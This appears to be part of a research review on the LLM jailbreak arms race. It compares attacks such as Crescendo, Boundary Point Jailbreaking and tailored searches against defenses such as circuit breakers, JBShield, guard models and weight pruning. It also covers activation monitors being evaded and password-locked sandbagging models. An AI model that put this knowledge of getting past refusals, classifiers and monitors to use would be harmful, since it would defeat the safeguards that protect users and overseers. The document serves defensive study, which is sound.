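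If H consists of many scattered regions, the defender can never show that D covers them all. Suppose 1,000 attacks, drawn at random from some collection, all fail. If 0.3% of the collection could succeed, the chance of 1,000 failures would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true share is probably below 0.3%. But this estimate doesn't apply to attacks outside the collection, where an adaptive attacker will look.

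A model has to represent the content of harmful text to write it, as Zou and colleagues argued, but representing the content is different from representing that it's harmful. A chemistry lesson and a dangerous recipe share most of their content, and a defense trained on harmful and harmless examples learns whatever separates those examples. The model might be able to write the same dangerous content without the activity the defense learned to recognize. Even the last layer only has to determine the next token, and few tokens are harmful by themselves.

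Researchers can test this by keeping a harmful answer fixed, changing what comes before it, and checking whether its representation moves.

### The same words in a different place

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) ran this test with Crescendo, an attack published two months before circuit breakers. Crescendo starts with harmless messages and escalates gradually over several turns, building on the model's replies. It needs only ordinary chat access.

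They first measured how often the attack works. They chose ten harmful requests that Llama-3-8B, with or without circuit breakers, wouldn't fulfill when asked directly. For each request, they ran 20 automated conversations against each version of the model. One language model wrote the attacker's messages and another judged the replies. The attacker had up to ten turns and ten chances to back up and try again.

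Crescendo succeeded in 54.2% of trials against the circuit-breaker model and 64.2% against the original. Circuit breakers stopped only about one in six of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, although they had held the average success rate of single-turn attacks to 3.8% in the original tests. With about 200 trials per model, the ten-point difference is about twice its standard error, so the true effect could be anywhere from near zero to nearly 20 points. The measured difference also varied widely between requests. Circuit breakers cut the success rate from 55.6% to 7.1% on one request, but the rate rose from 52.9% to 62.5% on another.

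Because the automated judge didn't always agree with them about what counted as a success, the researchers carried out five successful conversations by hand for the close analysis. They took the final harmful answer from each and fed the same words back to the model after only the last message, then after the last two turns, and so on up to the whole conversation.

To read the representations, they trained probes on the 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn exchanges used to train circuit breakers. On held-out exchanges of the same kind, the probe for the circuit-breaker model classified 99.9% of tokens correctly, and the probe for the original model classified 99.7% correctly.

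With the full Crescendo conversation in context, the same probes classified most of the harmful text in the answers as benign. The share of tokens they classified as harmful tended to fall as the conversation grew longer, usually with a sharp drop at the second turn. When Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same thing, the share rose significantly.

Two further tests examined which part of the conversation matters. Putting the whole exchange into a single user message hardly changed the readings, so the effect doesn't depend on the division into turns. Preventing the model from attending to its own earlier replies made the answer look more harmful in some conversations but had little effect in others.

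In these results, the model represented identical text differently depending on the context. This undercuts Zou and colleagues' claim that the way an attacker prompts the model doesn't affect how it represents harmful text.

The sample is only five conversations with one family of models, and the researchers chose them because the attacks succeeded. An answer represented in the harmful region would probably have triggered the circuit breaker, which would have kept that conversation out of the sample. Selection could therefore explain why the full conversations look benign, but not why the same answer looks more harmful when most of the conversation is removed.

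More seriously, the probes may not measure harmfulness. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have picked up some other difference between single-turn examples and long conversations. In that case, the 99.9% accuracy measures how well the probes distinguish two training sets. This would weaken the claim that Crescendo makes a model represent harmful text as benign, but it wouldn't help the defender much, because circuit breakers learned from the same single-turn examples and could easily have the same weakness.

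The original model's representations already shifted with context before circuit breaker training, following the same trend as the protected model's. Crescendo therefore looks more like an attack that uses cases the defense didn't cover than one that changed in response to the defense.

### Do different jailbreaks work the same way?

If every jailbreak shifted representations in the same way, a defender could learn the shift from a few attacks and reverse it for all of them. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found evidence for a shared shift. They collected 26 types of single-turn jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, then compared the model's representations of each request with and without the jailbreak:

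jailbreak vector = mean(with jailbreak − without jailbreak)

Suppose the plain requests average (3, 4) and the jailbreak versions average (3, 1). The jailbreak vector is the difference, (0, −3), and subtracting it moves a typical jailbreak back to (3, 4), where the model refuses. The main question is whether a vector from one type of jailbreak also stops other types.

Subtracting the vector for one type of jailbreak usually stopped other types too. On four models that were often vulnerable to jailbreaks, the researchers tested only jailbreaks that had already worked, so the success rate started at 100%. Subtracting the vector for any one type cut the average rate across all types to between 0% and 14%, while subtracting a random vector of the same length cut it to between 57% and 71%. On three of the models, subtracting a vector derived from machine-generated nonsense strings stopped every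 jailbreak in the test, including those in ordinary English.

In most of the models, successful jailbreaks moved representations away from the harmfulness direction, which is the average difference between the representations of harmful and harmless requests. When Ball and colleagues removed that component from the jailbreak vectors, the vectors became much less effective at preventing jailbreaks. On one model, the jailbreak success rate rose from 2% to 48%. On another, it rose only from 5% to 7%, so there the vectors must have been counteracting something else. The jailbreaks that most suppressed the harmfulness component also weren't the most successful. Ball and colleagues conclude that suppressing harmfulness is a central mechanism but not the only one.

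Reversing an attack doesn't prove how it worked. Subtracting a vector that points away from harmfulness amounts to adding harmfulness, and enough of that could make a model refuse almost anything. The intervention worked best on Qwen1.5-14B, where it stopped nearly every jailbreak. But it also lowered that model's score on a general knowledge test by up to 16 percentage points, so it evidently did more than return the representations to where they would have been without the attack.

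Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested whether a probe can recognize a kind of attack it has never seen, and reached a nearly opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict, from the last token of the prompt, whether each attempt would succeed. When the training data included every method, accuracy was above 80% on three models and at least 70% on two others, compared with 50% for guessing.

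Kirch and colleagues then left one attack method out of the training data and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and accuracy on individual methods was often worse than guessing. The exception was a model without safety fine-tuning, where the probes did better. They take the low accuracy as evidence that different jailbreaks exploit different features.

Another possible explanation is that the probes may have learned to identify each attack method and how often it succeeds. A probe could score well this way because some methods in the study almost never worked, while the best succeeded more than 90% of the time on one model. What it learned would be useless for a new method, even if all the methods shared a mechanism. Kirch and colleagues say their results don't rule out a universal feature that their probes couldn't capture. Whatever the explanation, a defender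 who relies on probes of this kind would miss new attacks.

What the probes detected does affect behavior, though. When the researchers pushed each model's activations away from what a small neural-network probe associated with attack success, compliance with plain harmful requests fell from 21.0% to 4.8%, averaged over the five models. Using a linear probe reduced it only to 15.2%.

The two studies are compatible if jailbreaks lead the model through different internal states to a similar end state. A correction applied near that end state would stop most of them, but a detector trained on only some of the earlier states would miss others. The *JPU* study found a similar pattern in a model's parameters.

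Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, mapped the differences more directly. They measured harmfulness and refusal separately, first at the end of the prompt and again over the first 32 tokens of the answer. The three types of attack left different traces in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Type of attack | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
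| Persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewriting by a second model | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Obfuscation | Suppressed | Suppressed | Weaker |

With the first two types of attack, the model represented its answer as harmful while writing it, but by then it was already complying. A defense that monitors the answer could catch attacks that a defense reading only the prompt would miss. This is good evidence for part of Zou and colleagues' argument, because harmful content hidden in the prompt became recognizable during the answer. The obfuscation attack was harder to recognize in both the prompt and the answer.

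Chua and colleagues then trained the model so that harmful text would activate both signals together, in the prompt and in the answer. The average success rate over four attacks fell from 43.0% to 9.2%, but the obfuscation attack's success rate only fell from 35.0% to 29.0%, and the model's representations of it stayed close to those of harmless text. Chua and colleagues explain that their training strengthens an existing harmfulness signal, which was almost absent under the obfuscation attack.

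A defense can still stop attacks that exploit a blind spot in the representations. Combining this training with preference training, which teaches the model to favor safe answers over harmful ones, cut the obfuscation attack's success rate to 6.0%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the combination also helped against obfuscation but made the other three attacks more successful. None of these attackers adapted to the defense, so a determined attacker could succeed at least this often.

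### Is there one direction or many?

Refusing a request is different from representing it as harmful, so the earlier finding that a single direction controls refusal does not show that harmful output also has a single internal signature. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* tested the difference by pushing models along a direction for each. Pushing along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing along the refusal direction tended to make them refuse without changing whether they judged the instructions harmful. Even fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely affected its representation of them as harmful.

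The angle between the two directions varies by layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that they nearly coincide around layer 12 and are closest to perpendicular in the late layers, from about 20 to 28. A defender who reads an early layer may therefore mistake the two for a single direction.

Refusal itself also has more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found groups of directions that all control refusal, each forming a cone. With two basic directions, r₁ and r₂, the cone contains every combination

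λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ are not negative

For example, if r₁ is (1, 0) and r₂ is (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are positive, and moving in any direction within it strengthens refusal. The study found cones with up to five dimensions in every model it tested.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* helps explain how one direction can seem sufficient to control refusal. The directions for its 11 categories of refusal typically have cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. Pushing along any of them has much the same effect, but erasing one usually leaves most refusals in place. Erasing a direction computed from all 11 categories removed 70% to 87% of refusals across three models. When the researchers broke the representations down into smaller features, they found a small set that all the categories share and many more that are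 specific to one or a few.

A model's refusal directions aren't independent, because suppressing a single well-chosen one removes most refusals. This resembles cross-resistance, in which one change lets a virus escape several treatments. Having many refusal directions helps the defender only if an attacker has to suppress each of them separately, as when a virus must change several targets at once.

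If the model can reach a harmful answer by several routes, the attacker has the advantage, because the defender has to block every route and the attacker needs only one. Evidence that refusal is simple is therefore not evidence that harmful output has a single representation.

### Suppression and removal

Circuit breakers don't remove a capability, which a defender might try to do if they can't block every route to it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* shows this with password-locked models, whose ability it describes as "gated, not destroyed." After circuit-breaker training, accuracy with the password stayed within four percentage points of its original ceiling. Switching off the small set of weights added by that training brought back the original password lock.

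The high accuracy with the password is unsurprising, because the training targeted only the model's activity when the password was missing. The second result is more informative, because the ability came back without any relearning. A chatbot user can't switch off the model's weights, but any prompt that gets around the block can still use the ability. The defense therefore depends on how completely it blocks the routes to that ability.

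Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, came closer to removal by deleting parts of the model. They had a jailbroken version write harmful answers and gave every weight a score:

score = weight × gradient

The gradient measures how the model's loss on the harmful answer changes as the weight increases. A higher loss means the model is less likely to write that answer. The score is the weight times its gradient. If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2, the score is −0.1, so setting the weight to zero should raise the loss by about 0.1. Orgad and colleagues deleted the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

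Deleting only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, at most about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, was enough to sharply reduce harmful answers under all the existing jailbreaks the researchers tried. The reduction persisted when they disabled refusal and wrote the opening of a harmful answer for the model, which often continued with incoherent text. General abilities mostly survived, but the model followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests, including some for financial advice.

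The effects of the deletions also carried over between types of harm. For example, deleting weights identified from malware requests also affected hate speech and instructions for physical harm. This is the strongest evidence that harmful answers depend on a shared mechanism. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) likewise traced the choice between refusing and producing harmful text to a sparse set of neurons in the final layer. However, those neurons appear only to control whether the model produces harmful text, not to store its content.

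Even the shared mechanism that Orgad and colleagues found may not be a necessary feature of harmful text. Harmful answers and ordinary abilities were much harder to separate in models trained only to predict text. In one family of models with saved versions from each stage of training, a separation that didn't depend on refusal appeared once developers trained the model to prefer safe answers. If harmful output always required the same small set of weights, those weights should have been just as separable before safety training. The mechanism seems to be partly a product of that training, so developers may be able to strengthen it, but a model can also produce harmful text without it.

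The pruned models could still recognize harmful requests and explain why they were harmful. Much of the underlying knowledge had also survived, since fine-tuning the models on harmful examples largely restored their ability to comply. In some cases recovery was incomplete, and the answers had the form of harmful content but lacked usable detail. RMU also left some hazardous knowledge in place.

This is a serious weakness for a model with public weights, because anyone can do the fine-tuning. A chatbot user can't, so a deep enough block could work as well as removal against that user. But Orgad and colleagues tested existing jailbreaks, not ones designed to get around the missing weights, so we don't know whether a prompt alone could do that.

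## When the defender answers, does the next evasion cost more?

Researchers who break a defense usually publish the success rate and stop there. A real defender would respond, and attackers would then need another way to evade the defense. Whether attackers have the advantage in the long run depends on how much effort each further evasion takes.

A pathogen pays for escape by growing or spreading more slowly. Someone attacking a language model can pay in computing, in the number of attempts, or in the quality of the answer they finally get. These costs multiply:

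cost of a useful answer = computing per attempt × attempts per success ÷ share of answers that are still useful

Suppose a new defense doubles the computing each attempt needs, lowers the success rate from one attempt in two to one in ten, and makes half of the answers that get through useless. A useful answer then takes 2 × 5 × 2 = 20 times as much computing, although no single change raises the total more than fivefold.

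### Breaking and rebuilding JBShield

The detector JBShield flags a prompt only if two scores both reach their thresholds. Its developers tested it on Llama-3-8B against an attacker who tried to shift both scores, and reported that the attack had a 0% success rate. Derya and Sunar point out that the developers described this attack only briefly and had not released code for it.

They built their own attack, with white-box access to both the model and the detector and a limit of 600 search steps per request. An early version that ignored the detector succeeded 6.1% of the time, while the best version that took the detector into account succeeded 53.4% of the time. The 53.4% excludes 12 of the 100 requests, for which the search produced no candidate, so the attacker got harmful answers past the detector on 47 of the 100. JBShield's second component, which adjusts the model's representations,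 lowered the 53.4% rate to 30.7%.

A defender's easiest response is to refit the same detector. Derya and Sunar did this with 10 to 50 examples of each kind of prompt and ran the attack again each time. The attack's success rate ranged from 43.6% to 64.1% and did not tend to fall as the number of examples grew, so refitting the flawed design evidently did not help the defender.

So they replaced the design with Representation Trajectory Verification, which looks for unusual alignment with the refusal direction across 15 readings, taken from three layers at each of the last five positions. It caught all 164 prompts they had collected from the old attack, at a setting that also flags about one ordinary prompt in 20. At a setting that flags one ordinary prompt in 100, it caught 81%.

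Derya and Sunar then attacked the replacement, again with full knowledge of how it worked. The best attack succeeded on 7% of requests. Its searches averaged 514.5 steps, compared with 39.6 against JBShield, and they base their figure of 13 times the computation on that ratio.

The factor of 13 compares steps per search, but most searches against the new detector fail, and the attacker has to run those too. At 514.5 steps per request and 7 successes per 100 requests, one success takes about 7,350 steps. Against JBShield, one success takes about 74 steps, or about 230 if we add the 12 requests for which the search apparently ran to its limit and produced nothing. By this estimate, getting a harmful answer takes 30 to 100 times as much computation against the new detector as against JBShield.

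The searches behind that average varied widely. Those that succeeded took 181 steps on average, less than five times the old figure, while most of the others used all 600 steps and failed. Derya and Sunar think the successes came from requests whose representations were already close to those of harmless prompts. If so, the detector makes a few requests only slightly harder and blocks the rest, at least for this attack. That hinders an attacker who wants one particular answer, but one who would accept any harmful answer can abandon the difficult requests early and use far fewer steps.

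### Why did the rebuilt detector hold?

Derya and Sunar attribute the result to a conflict between the attacker's two goals. The attacker has to suppress refusal so that the model will answer, and also make the representations look normal so that the detector won't flag them. According to them, these goals require pushing the readings in opposite directions. The attack suppressed refusal for 95% of requests, but it failed because it couldn't match the normal profile.

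The explanation is less convincing than the result. A harmless prompt doesn't trigger refusal, so suppressing refusal ought to make a harmful prompt look more like a harmless one. The paper's measurements don't settle the question, because they show harmful prompts aligning less closely with the refusal direction than harmless ones, when the reverse should be true. If evading the detector conflicted with suppressing refusal, we might also expect some prompts to evade the detector while the model still refused, but none did in the 200 searches across two versions of the attack.

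The number of readings may matter more. At layer 18, which the old attack targeted, its prompts fell between the harmless and harmful profiles, but by layer 32 the model's processing had moved them back toward the harmful profile. An attacker who changes the text to fix one reading disturbs others, and has to get all 15 close to normal at the same time. This resembles a virus having to change several antibody targets at once, though the 15 readings are far from independent because they measure related directions in neighboring positions.

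The new detector also did worse than JBShield against some familiar attacks. When a second language model rewrote the request in fluent English, the new detector caught 58% of the resulting prompts and JBShield caught 77%. On another well-known automated attack, the new detector caught 72% and JBShield 97%. JBShield had an advantage here because it had examples of each attack to learn from.

An attacker could therefore avoid the demanding search. In *EvoDefense*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured a 26.6% success rate for the rewriting attack on Llama-3-8B with no added defense. If the new detector misses 42% of those prompts, about 11% of requests would still get through, which is more than with the tailored attack, and the attacker would need only chat access. This estimate is rough because it combines two groups' experiments and assumes that the prompts the detector misses work as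 often as those it catches. But it shows why the effort needed for the next evasion has to be measured by the easiest attack available.

Caution is also warranted because Derya and Sunar built both the new detector and the two attacks on it, tested one small model from 2024, and left out attackers who can feed the model arbitrary numbers in place of words. The cycle also ends on the defender's move because they stopped there. JBShield looked even better at the same stage, when only its developers had attacked it.

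### Longer contests

A few projects run attackers and defenders against each other for many rounds. Most of them test defenses that work on text, so their results tell us about the arms race in general but only indirectly about defenses that use internal representations.

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison across rounds. The defender is a guard model that reads the text of a prompt and labels it safe or unsafe. The attacker draws on a pool of strategies that grows from 50 to 200 during the contest. Some strategies come from public sources, and a program produces others by altering and combining existing ones. A new strategy enters the pool only if it succeeds at least 80% of the time against a small test model. The pool meets Lewontin's three conditions, so it evolves in the literal sense. After each update, the guard trains on attacks aimed at its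 current version and on harmless prompts disguised in the same ways, so that it can't just learn to flag anything unusual.

Qi and colleagues saved seven versions each of the attacker and the guard, and ran every attacker against every guard. Later attackers did better against earlier guards. For example, the attacker with 150 strategies succeeded 84% of the time against the guard from the 50-strategy stage. Later guards also held up better against earlier attackers. New attackers kept finding gaps, but new guards didn't lose the ability to stop old attacks, as they would have if the two sides were going in circles.

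The better test used families of attack that neither side had encountered during the contest. Their success rate fell from 54% against the earliest guard to 26% against the last. When the attacker's pool stayed at its original 50 strategies, the rate fell only to 49%, so most of the improvement depended on the attacker continuing to develop. An attacker with a new kind of attack would need about four tries per success instead of two, which is a modest increase after 20 rounds of training. The unfamiliar attacks were also fixed in advance, and an attacker who tuned them to the guard would presumably do better.

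Withstanding one attacker for many rounds is also weak evidence that a model will withstand the next. Qi and colleagues ran their attacker against four models that two earlier projects had hardened through the same kind of contest. It succeeded on 92% to 100% of requests, after an average of 3 to 21 queries.

*CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, language models that act through tools such as email or banking software. Its defense retrains the agent to ignore prompt injections and carry on with the user's task. It works on text and behavior and doesn't use the model's internal representations.

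Their experiment is useful because they froze each side in turn. These are the attack success rates over ten rounds:

| Who adapts | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 29.4% | 3.2% |
| Only the defender | 40.4% | 0% |
| Only the attacker | 27.3% | 66.2% |

When the defender was frozen, the attacker more than doubled its success rate, as believers in the arms race would predict. When both sides adapted, the defender gained the advantage. Assuming the attacker put the same effort into every round, each success in the last round took about nine times as much effort as in the first. When only the defender adapted, it learned to stop the fixed attacks almost completely within three rounds and had little left to learn.

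The defense also held up fairly well against attackers it hadn't trained with. Two sets of attacks that other groups designed to adapt to the defense they face succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time, compared with 18.9% and 17.5% against the strongest alternative. Both rates against this defense are two to four times what its own training partner achieved in the last round, so the ninefold increase probably overstates what a new attacker would face. The training didn't make the agent less useful. On one base model, it completed 77.9% of ordinary tasks, up from 63.2% before.

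There is less multi-round evidence on defenses that use representations. Leng and colleagues built an immune-inspired detector, called both MAAG and IMAG, that first compares each new prompt with earlier representations stored in its memory. Two language-model agents then draft an answer and check whether it is safe. Detection improved from the first round of attacks to the fifth and again to the tenth, but stayed flat when the researchers switched off the updates.

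Recognition of known attacks improved. The prompts came from six published methods, and no attacker tried to produce prompts unlike those in the memory. It is also unclear how much the stored representations contribute. In one set of tests, average accuracy over the six attacks was 70% for the full system, 71% without the memory comparison, and 50% with only the memory comparison. The memory comparison alone missed every prompt from one kind of obfuscation attack. These figures suggest that most of the system's accuracy came from the agents that read the text.

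*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) found that more than 70 rounds of retraining did not stop attacks from evading an activation monitor, although evasion reduced quality on one complex task.

Together with the JBShield case, this suggests that how the defender responds matters more than how often. Refitting JBShield on more examples barely changed the attack's success rate, whereas a detector with a different design cut it to 7%. But one redesign, tested only by its own designers, is very little evidence for a general rule.

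### How many attempts does it take?

A well-funded attacker can easily afford the computing. The number of attempts needed can be a more serious obstacle, because each failed attempt on a commercial service gives the company a chance to notice and close the account.

The defense in Li and colleagues' EvoDefense experiments also works on text alone. It passes suspicious requests to a guard model, which writes a summary of the request with instructions about what to refuse. The chatbot answers that summary, and if a second model judges the answer unsafe, the guard tries again. Li and colleagues recorded these attempts as "rounds", and most of the benefit comes by the second. On Qwen-7B, the attack in which a language model rewrites the request succeeded 8.1% of the time after one round, 2.8% after two and 3.4% after ten. The guard corrects itself within one conversation but doesn't change between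 attacks, so all these attempts count as a single round of the arms race.

To measure the attacker's effort, Li and colleagues used an automated black-box attack that revises its approach for up to 20 iterations per request. They report that successes took about twice as many iterations with the defense in place. As with JBShield, that leaves out the failures. The reported averages are too low to include requests on which the attacker used all 20 iterations and gave up, so we can add those:

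iterations per success = average for a success + 20 × (failures / successes)

| Model | Success rate, undefended and defended | Average iterations for a success | Iterations per success, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 30.5%, 6.3% | 7.9, 15.6 | 53, 313 |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.3%, 7.5% | 8.9, 15.6 | 39, 262 |
| Vicuna-7B | 38.4%, 5.6% | 7.5, 16.7 | 40, 354 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.3%, 11.3% | 6.1, 15.3 | 30, 172 |

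Counting failed attempts, a successful attack takes six to nine times as much effort with the defense in place as without it. Ordinary users see almost no loss in answer quality. On Qwen-7B, an automated judge preferred the model's answers to a reference model's answers 78.0% of the time with the defense and 79.8% without it.

However, attack methods are improving too, and those improvements can cancel an increase of that size. Qi and colleagues ran seven attacks against the same commercial models, allowing up to 60 queries per request. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, a method from 2023 succeeded on 1.5% of requests, or about 4,000 queries per success. (That figure rests on about six successes, so it could easily be off by half.) Against the same model, the best of the other five methods took about 146 queries per success, and Qi and colleagues' own attack took 36. On GPT-5.5, the range was narrower,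 from about 157 queries per success with the 2023 method to 20 with the newest.

These figures exclude the extra work of building the strategy pool, but an attacker does that work once and can then use the pool for any number of requests. The model that writes the attacks is open and has only 7 billion parameters, so running it takes little compute. A defense that multiplies the attempts needed by eight therefore gives lasting protection only if attackers' tools don't improve or the defender keeps responding.

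### Does the answer get worse?

Attackers want a useful answer, and a jailbreak can spoil it. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, named this loss and defined it as

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy counts only the cases where the model didn't refuse, so the tax measures answer quality separately from how often the attack works. If a model's accuracy is normally 90% and falls to 45% when jailbroken, the tax is 50%.

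Measuring the tax on harmful requests is difficult, because judging whether a weapon design would work takes an expert, and even an expert can't tell whether the model could have done better. Nikolić and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to refuse harmless subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, then jailbreaking the models and marking their answers. They also reworded math problems to seem dangerous, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse them without any extra training. To make sure the rewording didn't cause mistakes, they kept only questions the model could still solve when they replaced the dangerous things with unicorns and potions.

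Across eight kinds of attack, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, and attacks with similar success rates had very different taxes. The highest taxes came from attacks in which a second language model reworked the request. One of these had a tax of 91% on school mathematics, which means a model that normally solves 90 problems in 100 would solve about 8. Attacks that left the question unchanged reduced accuracy much less. So in 2025, an attacker could get past a model's refusals nearly every time and still get mostly wrong answers.

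A year later, this protection had largely disappeared for the strongest models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five of Anthropic's Claude models and tested the jailbroken models on multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology and laboratory work. Professional testers had developed most of the jailbreaks against deployed safeguards. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning lost 7.7%.

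Most of the difference seems to come from encoding. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks encode the request, so a model has to decode it before working on the question. The researchers read transcripts and found that Opus 4.5 could decode several schemes that Haiku 4.5 could not. A more capable model decodes the request more easily and has more capacity left for the question, so the tax should keep shrinking as models improve.

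Jailbreaks still reduce performance more on harder tasks. Averaged over the models, the loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mainly tested recall. In a preliminary test of Opus 4.6 on an agentic task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40%. Multiple-choice questions probably also understate the loss for an attacker who needs a complete written procedure, because a model can guess the right answer without understanding the question.

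The comparison with immune escape depends on whether stronger evasion makes the answers worse. Zhu and colleagues tested this on three models behind Anthropic's classifiers, which screen requests and answers for dangerous biology. The classifiers blocked nearly everything with most of the 28 jailbreaks. Some elaborate codes got past them 52% to 92% of the time, but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. If these had been the only attacks, the results would have shown a clear trade-off between evasion and accuracy.

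Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that needs only black-box access, evaded the classifiers on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful prompts and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%. A single run produced 135 versions of the attack, and the versions that evaded the classifiers best did not lead to worse answers than the others. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model can answer normally because the attack works on the classifier and leaves the question intact. They advise developers not to count on a "jailbreak tax", a loss of answer quality caused by the jailbreak, when arguing that a model is safe. Their conclusion is easier to believe because Anthropic would benefit from the opposite one.

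Of the three burdens on attackers, the evidence is therefore least favorable to defenders on loss of quality. The computing needed per successful attack rose steeply in the JBShield case, and the number of attempts rose severalfold in the contests over text. Loss of quality mainly affects attackers with crude methods or weak models, and a stronger attacker can avoid most of it.

Defenses that use representations might still do better on this point. An attacker can fool a separate classifier without changing how the model works out its answer. To evade a probe inside the model, the attacker has to change representations that the model also uses to write, which could make the answer worse. The late stuttering of the circuit-breaker model under the attack by Geisler and colleagues is one hint of this. Honeypots also spoil answers, but by design, so an attacker would get worse answers however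 easy the evasion was.

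## Do defenses bring new attacks into being, or expose old ones?

If a defense invites an attack, then the attack would not exist, or would not have spread, without the defense. Three observations together would support that claim:

1. The attack appears after the defense.
2. Its advantage over older attacks is larger where the defense is in place than where it isn't.
3. People take it up because the defense is in use.

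Timing alone is weak evidence that a defense led to an attack, because researchers publish new attacks all the time and some will follow any given defense. Biologists use the second condition to distinguish a specialist variant, which has an advantage only in immune hosts, from a generalist such as Delta, which would have spread anyway. The third condition matters because an attack that one laboratory builds and nobody copies hasn't spread.

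### Which came first?

Crescendo, the gradual multi-turn attack that got past circuit breakers about half the time, appeared in April 2024, and circuit breakers followed in June. The attack was therefore standing variation rather than a response to the defense. It also succeeded slightly more often against the unprotected model than against the protected one. Crescendo still works on models released two years later. In *RedDarwin*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a fixed form of it against seven recent models and got harmful answers to 42% of 50 requests on average.

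Many other published attacks are also older than circuit breakers, so attackers already had plenty to try when the defense was released. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) lists 32 jailbreak methods by date, the last from November 2024, and at least 18 of them had appeared by the end of February 2024. The list is one study's selection and is not exhaustive.

Nasr and colleagues also say that they propose no fundamentally new attack and that known ones are enough when the attacker adapts them carefully. That fits their finding that prompt-based defenses didn't measurably change which types of attack worked.

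### Attacks made for one defense

Some attacks meet the first two conditions. The clearest cases are attacks on a separate detector, because they would have no purpose without it. Derya and Sunar's attack on JBShield, for example, did far better once it took the detector into account. Another is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers.

Nasr and colleagues mention an older case that seems to have happened in ordinary use. Around the release of GPT-3.5, developers began adding short instructions to a model's prompt to stop it from leaking information, and attackers quickly learned to write instructions that canceled them. Attackers would have had no reason to do this before developers added the defensive instructions.

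Attacks on defenses built into the model are harder to classify. The improved search by Geisler and colleagues raised the success rate by 21 percentage points against circuit breakers and by 38 against the unprotected model, so it seems to be a general-purpose attack.

The picture changes if we count computing time. Each run of the new search takes at least twice as long as a run of the old one. Dividing the running times by the success rates gives the time per harmful answer:

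| | Old search | New search |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 31 minutes | 30 minutes to 2.5 hours |
| Circuit breakers | 9 hours | 1.6 to 8 hours |

Against the unprotected model, the new search saves almost no time and may take much longer. Against circuit breakers, it saves time even in the worst case. These estimates are rough because the timings come from the unprotected model and the old search succeeded only about four times against circuit breakers. But they show how a defense can make an attack worth using, even when that attack works better against an undefended model. The new search could have been invented without circuit breakers, but they give attackers a reason to choose it.

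An attack that beats a defense can also be developed independently of it. In *Claudini*, AI agents developed attack methods on three older open models unrelated to the eventual target. Their task was to find 15 tokens that would make a model produce ten randomly chosen ones, which involved no harmful content. The best method still beat MetaSecAlign, which is trained to resist planted instructions, every time. The final search used MetaSecAlign's weights, but the method was developed without using the defense, although anyone who looked only at the dates would have counted it as a response.

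Here is how these attacks do on the three conditions:

| Attack and defense | Appeared after the defense | Larger advantage with the defense | Evidence that people took it up because of the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo, circuit breakers | No | No | None |
| Improved search, circuit breakers | Yes | Only in computing time | None |
| Tailored attack, JBShield | Yes | Yes | None |
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking, Anthropic's classifiers | Yes | Yes | None |
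| Canceling instructions, early prompt defenses | Yes | Yes | Some, but anecdotal |
| Agent-written method, MetaSecAlign | Yes | Unlikely | None |

The first three attacks target representation-level defenses, and none of them meets all three conditions. The third condition is hard to meet partly because these are research defenses, which few people other than researchers have a reason to attack.

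Researchers have a strong reason to attack a published defense. It comes with a name, a claimed success rate and often code, and breaking it produces another paper. *The Jailbreak Arms Race (And Why Defense Keeps Losing)*, an opinion post, argues that reviewers accept an attack that works on one model but expect a defense to stop every attack, and its author knows researchers who left defense work for that reason. This is one person's impression, but if it's right, "invite" describes academic research quite well, and the published record will exaggerate how often defenses provoke new attacks from people who actually want the harmful answers.

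### What happened on forums and in real conversations?

Records of real use are the best place to look for the third condition. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreaks shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. The average length of the jailbreaks grew over the year, with peaks in June, September and November, when OpenAI released more secure versions of ChatGPT.

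We would expect that pattern if attackers were responding to defenses, but length is a poor measure of progress because longer jailbreaks were not reliably more successful (the rank correlation was 0.16, too small to distinguish from zero). The peak months also did not include March, when OpenAI released GPT-4.

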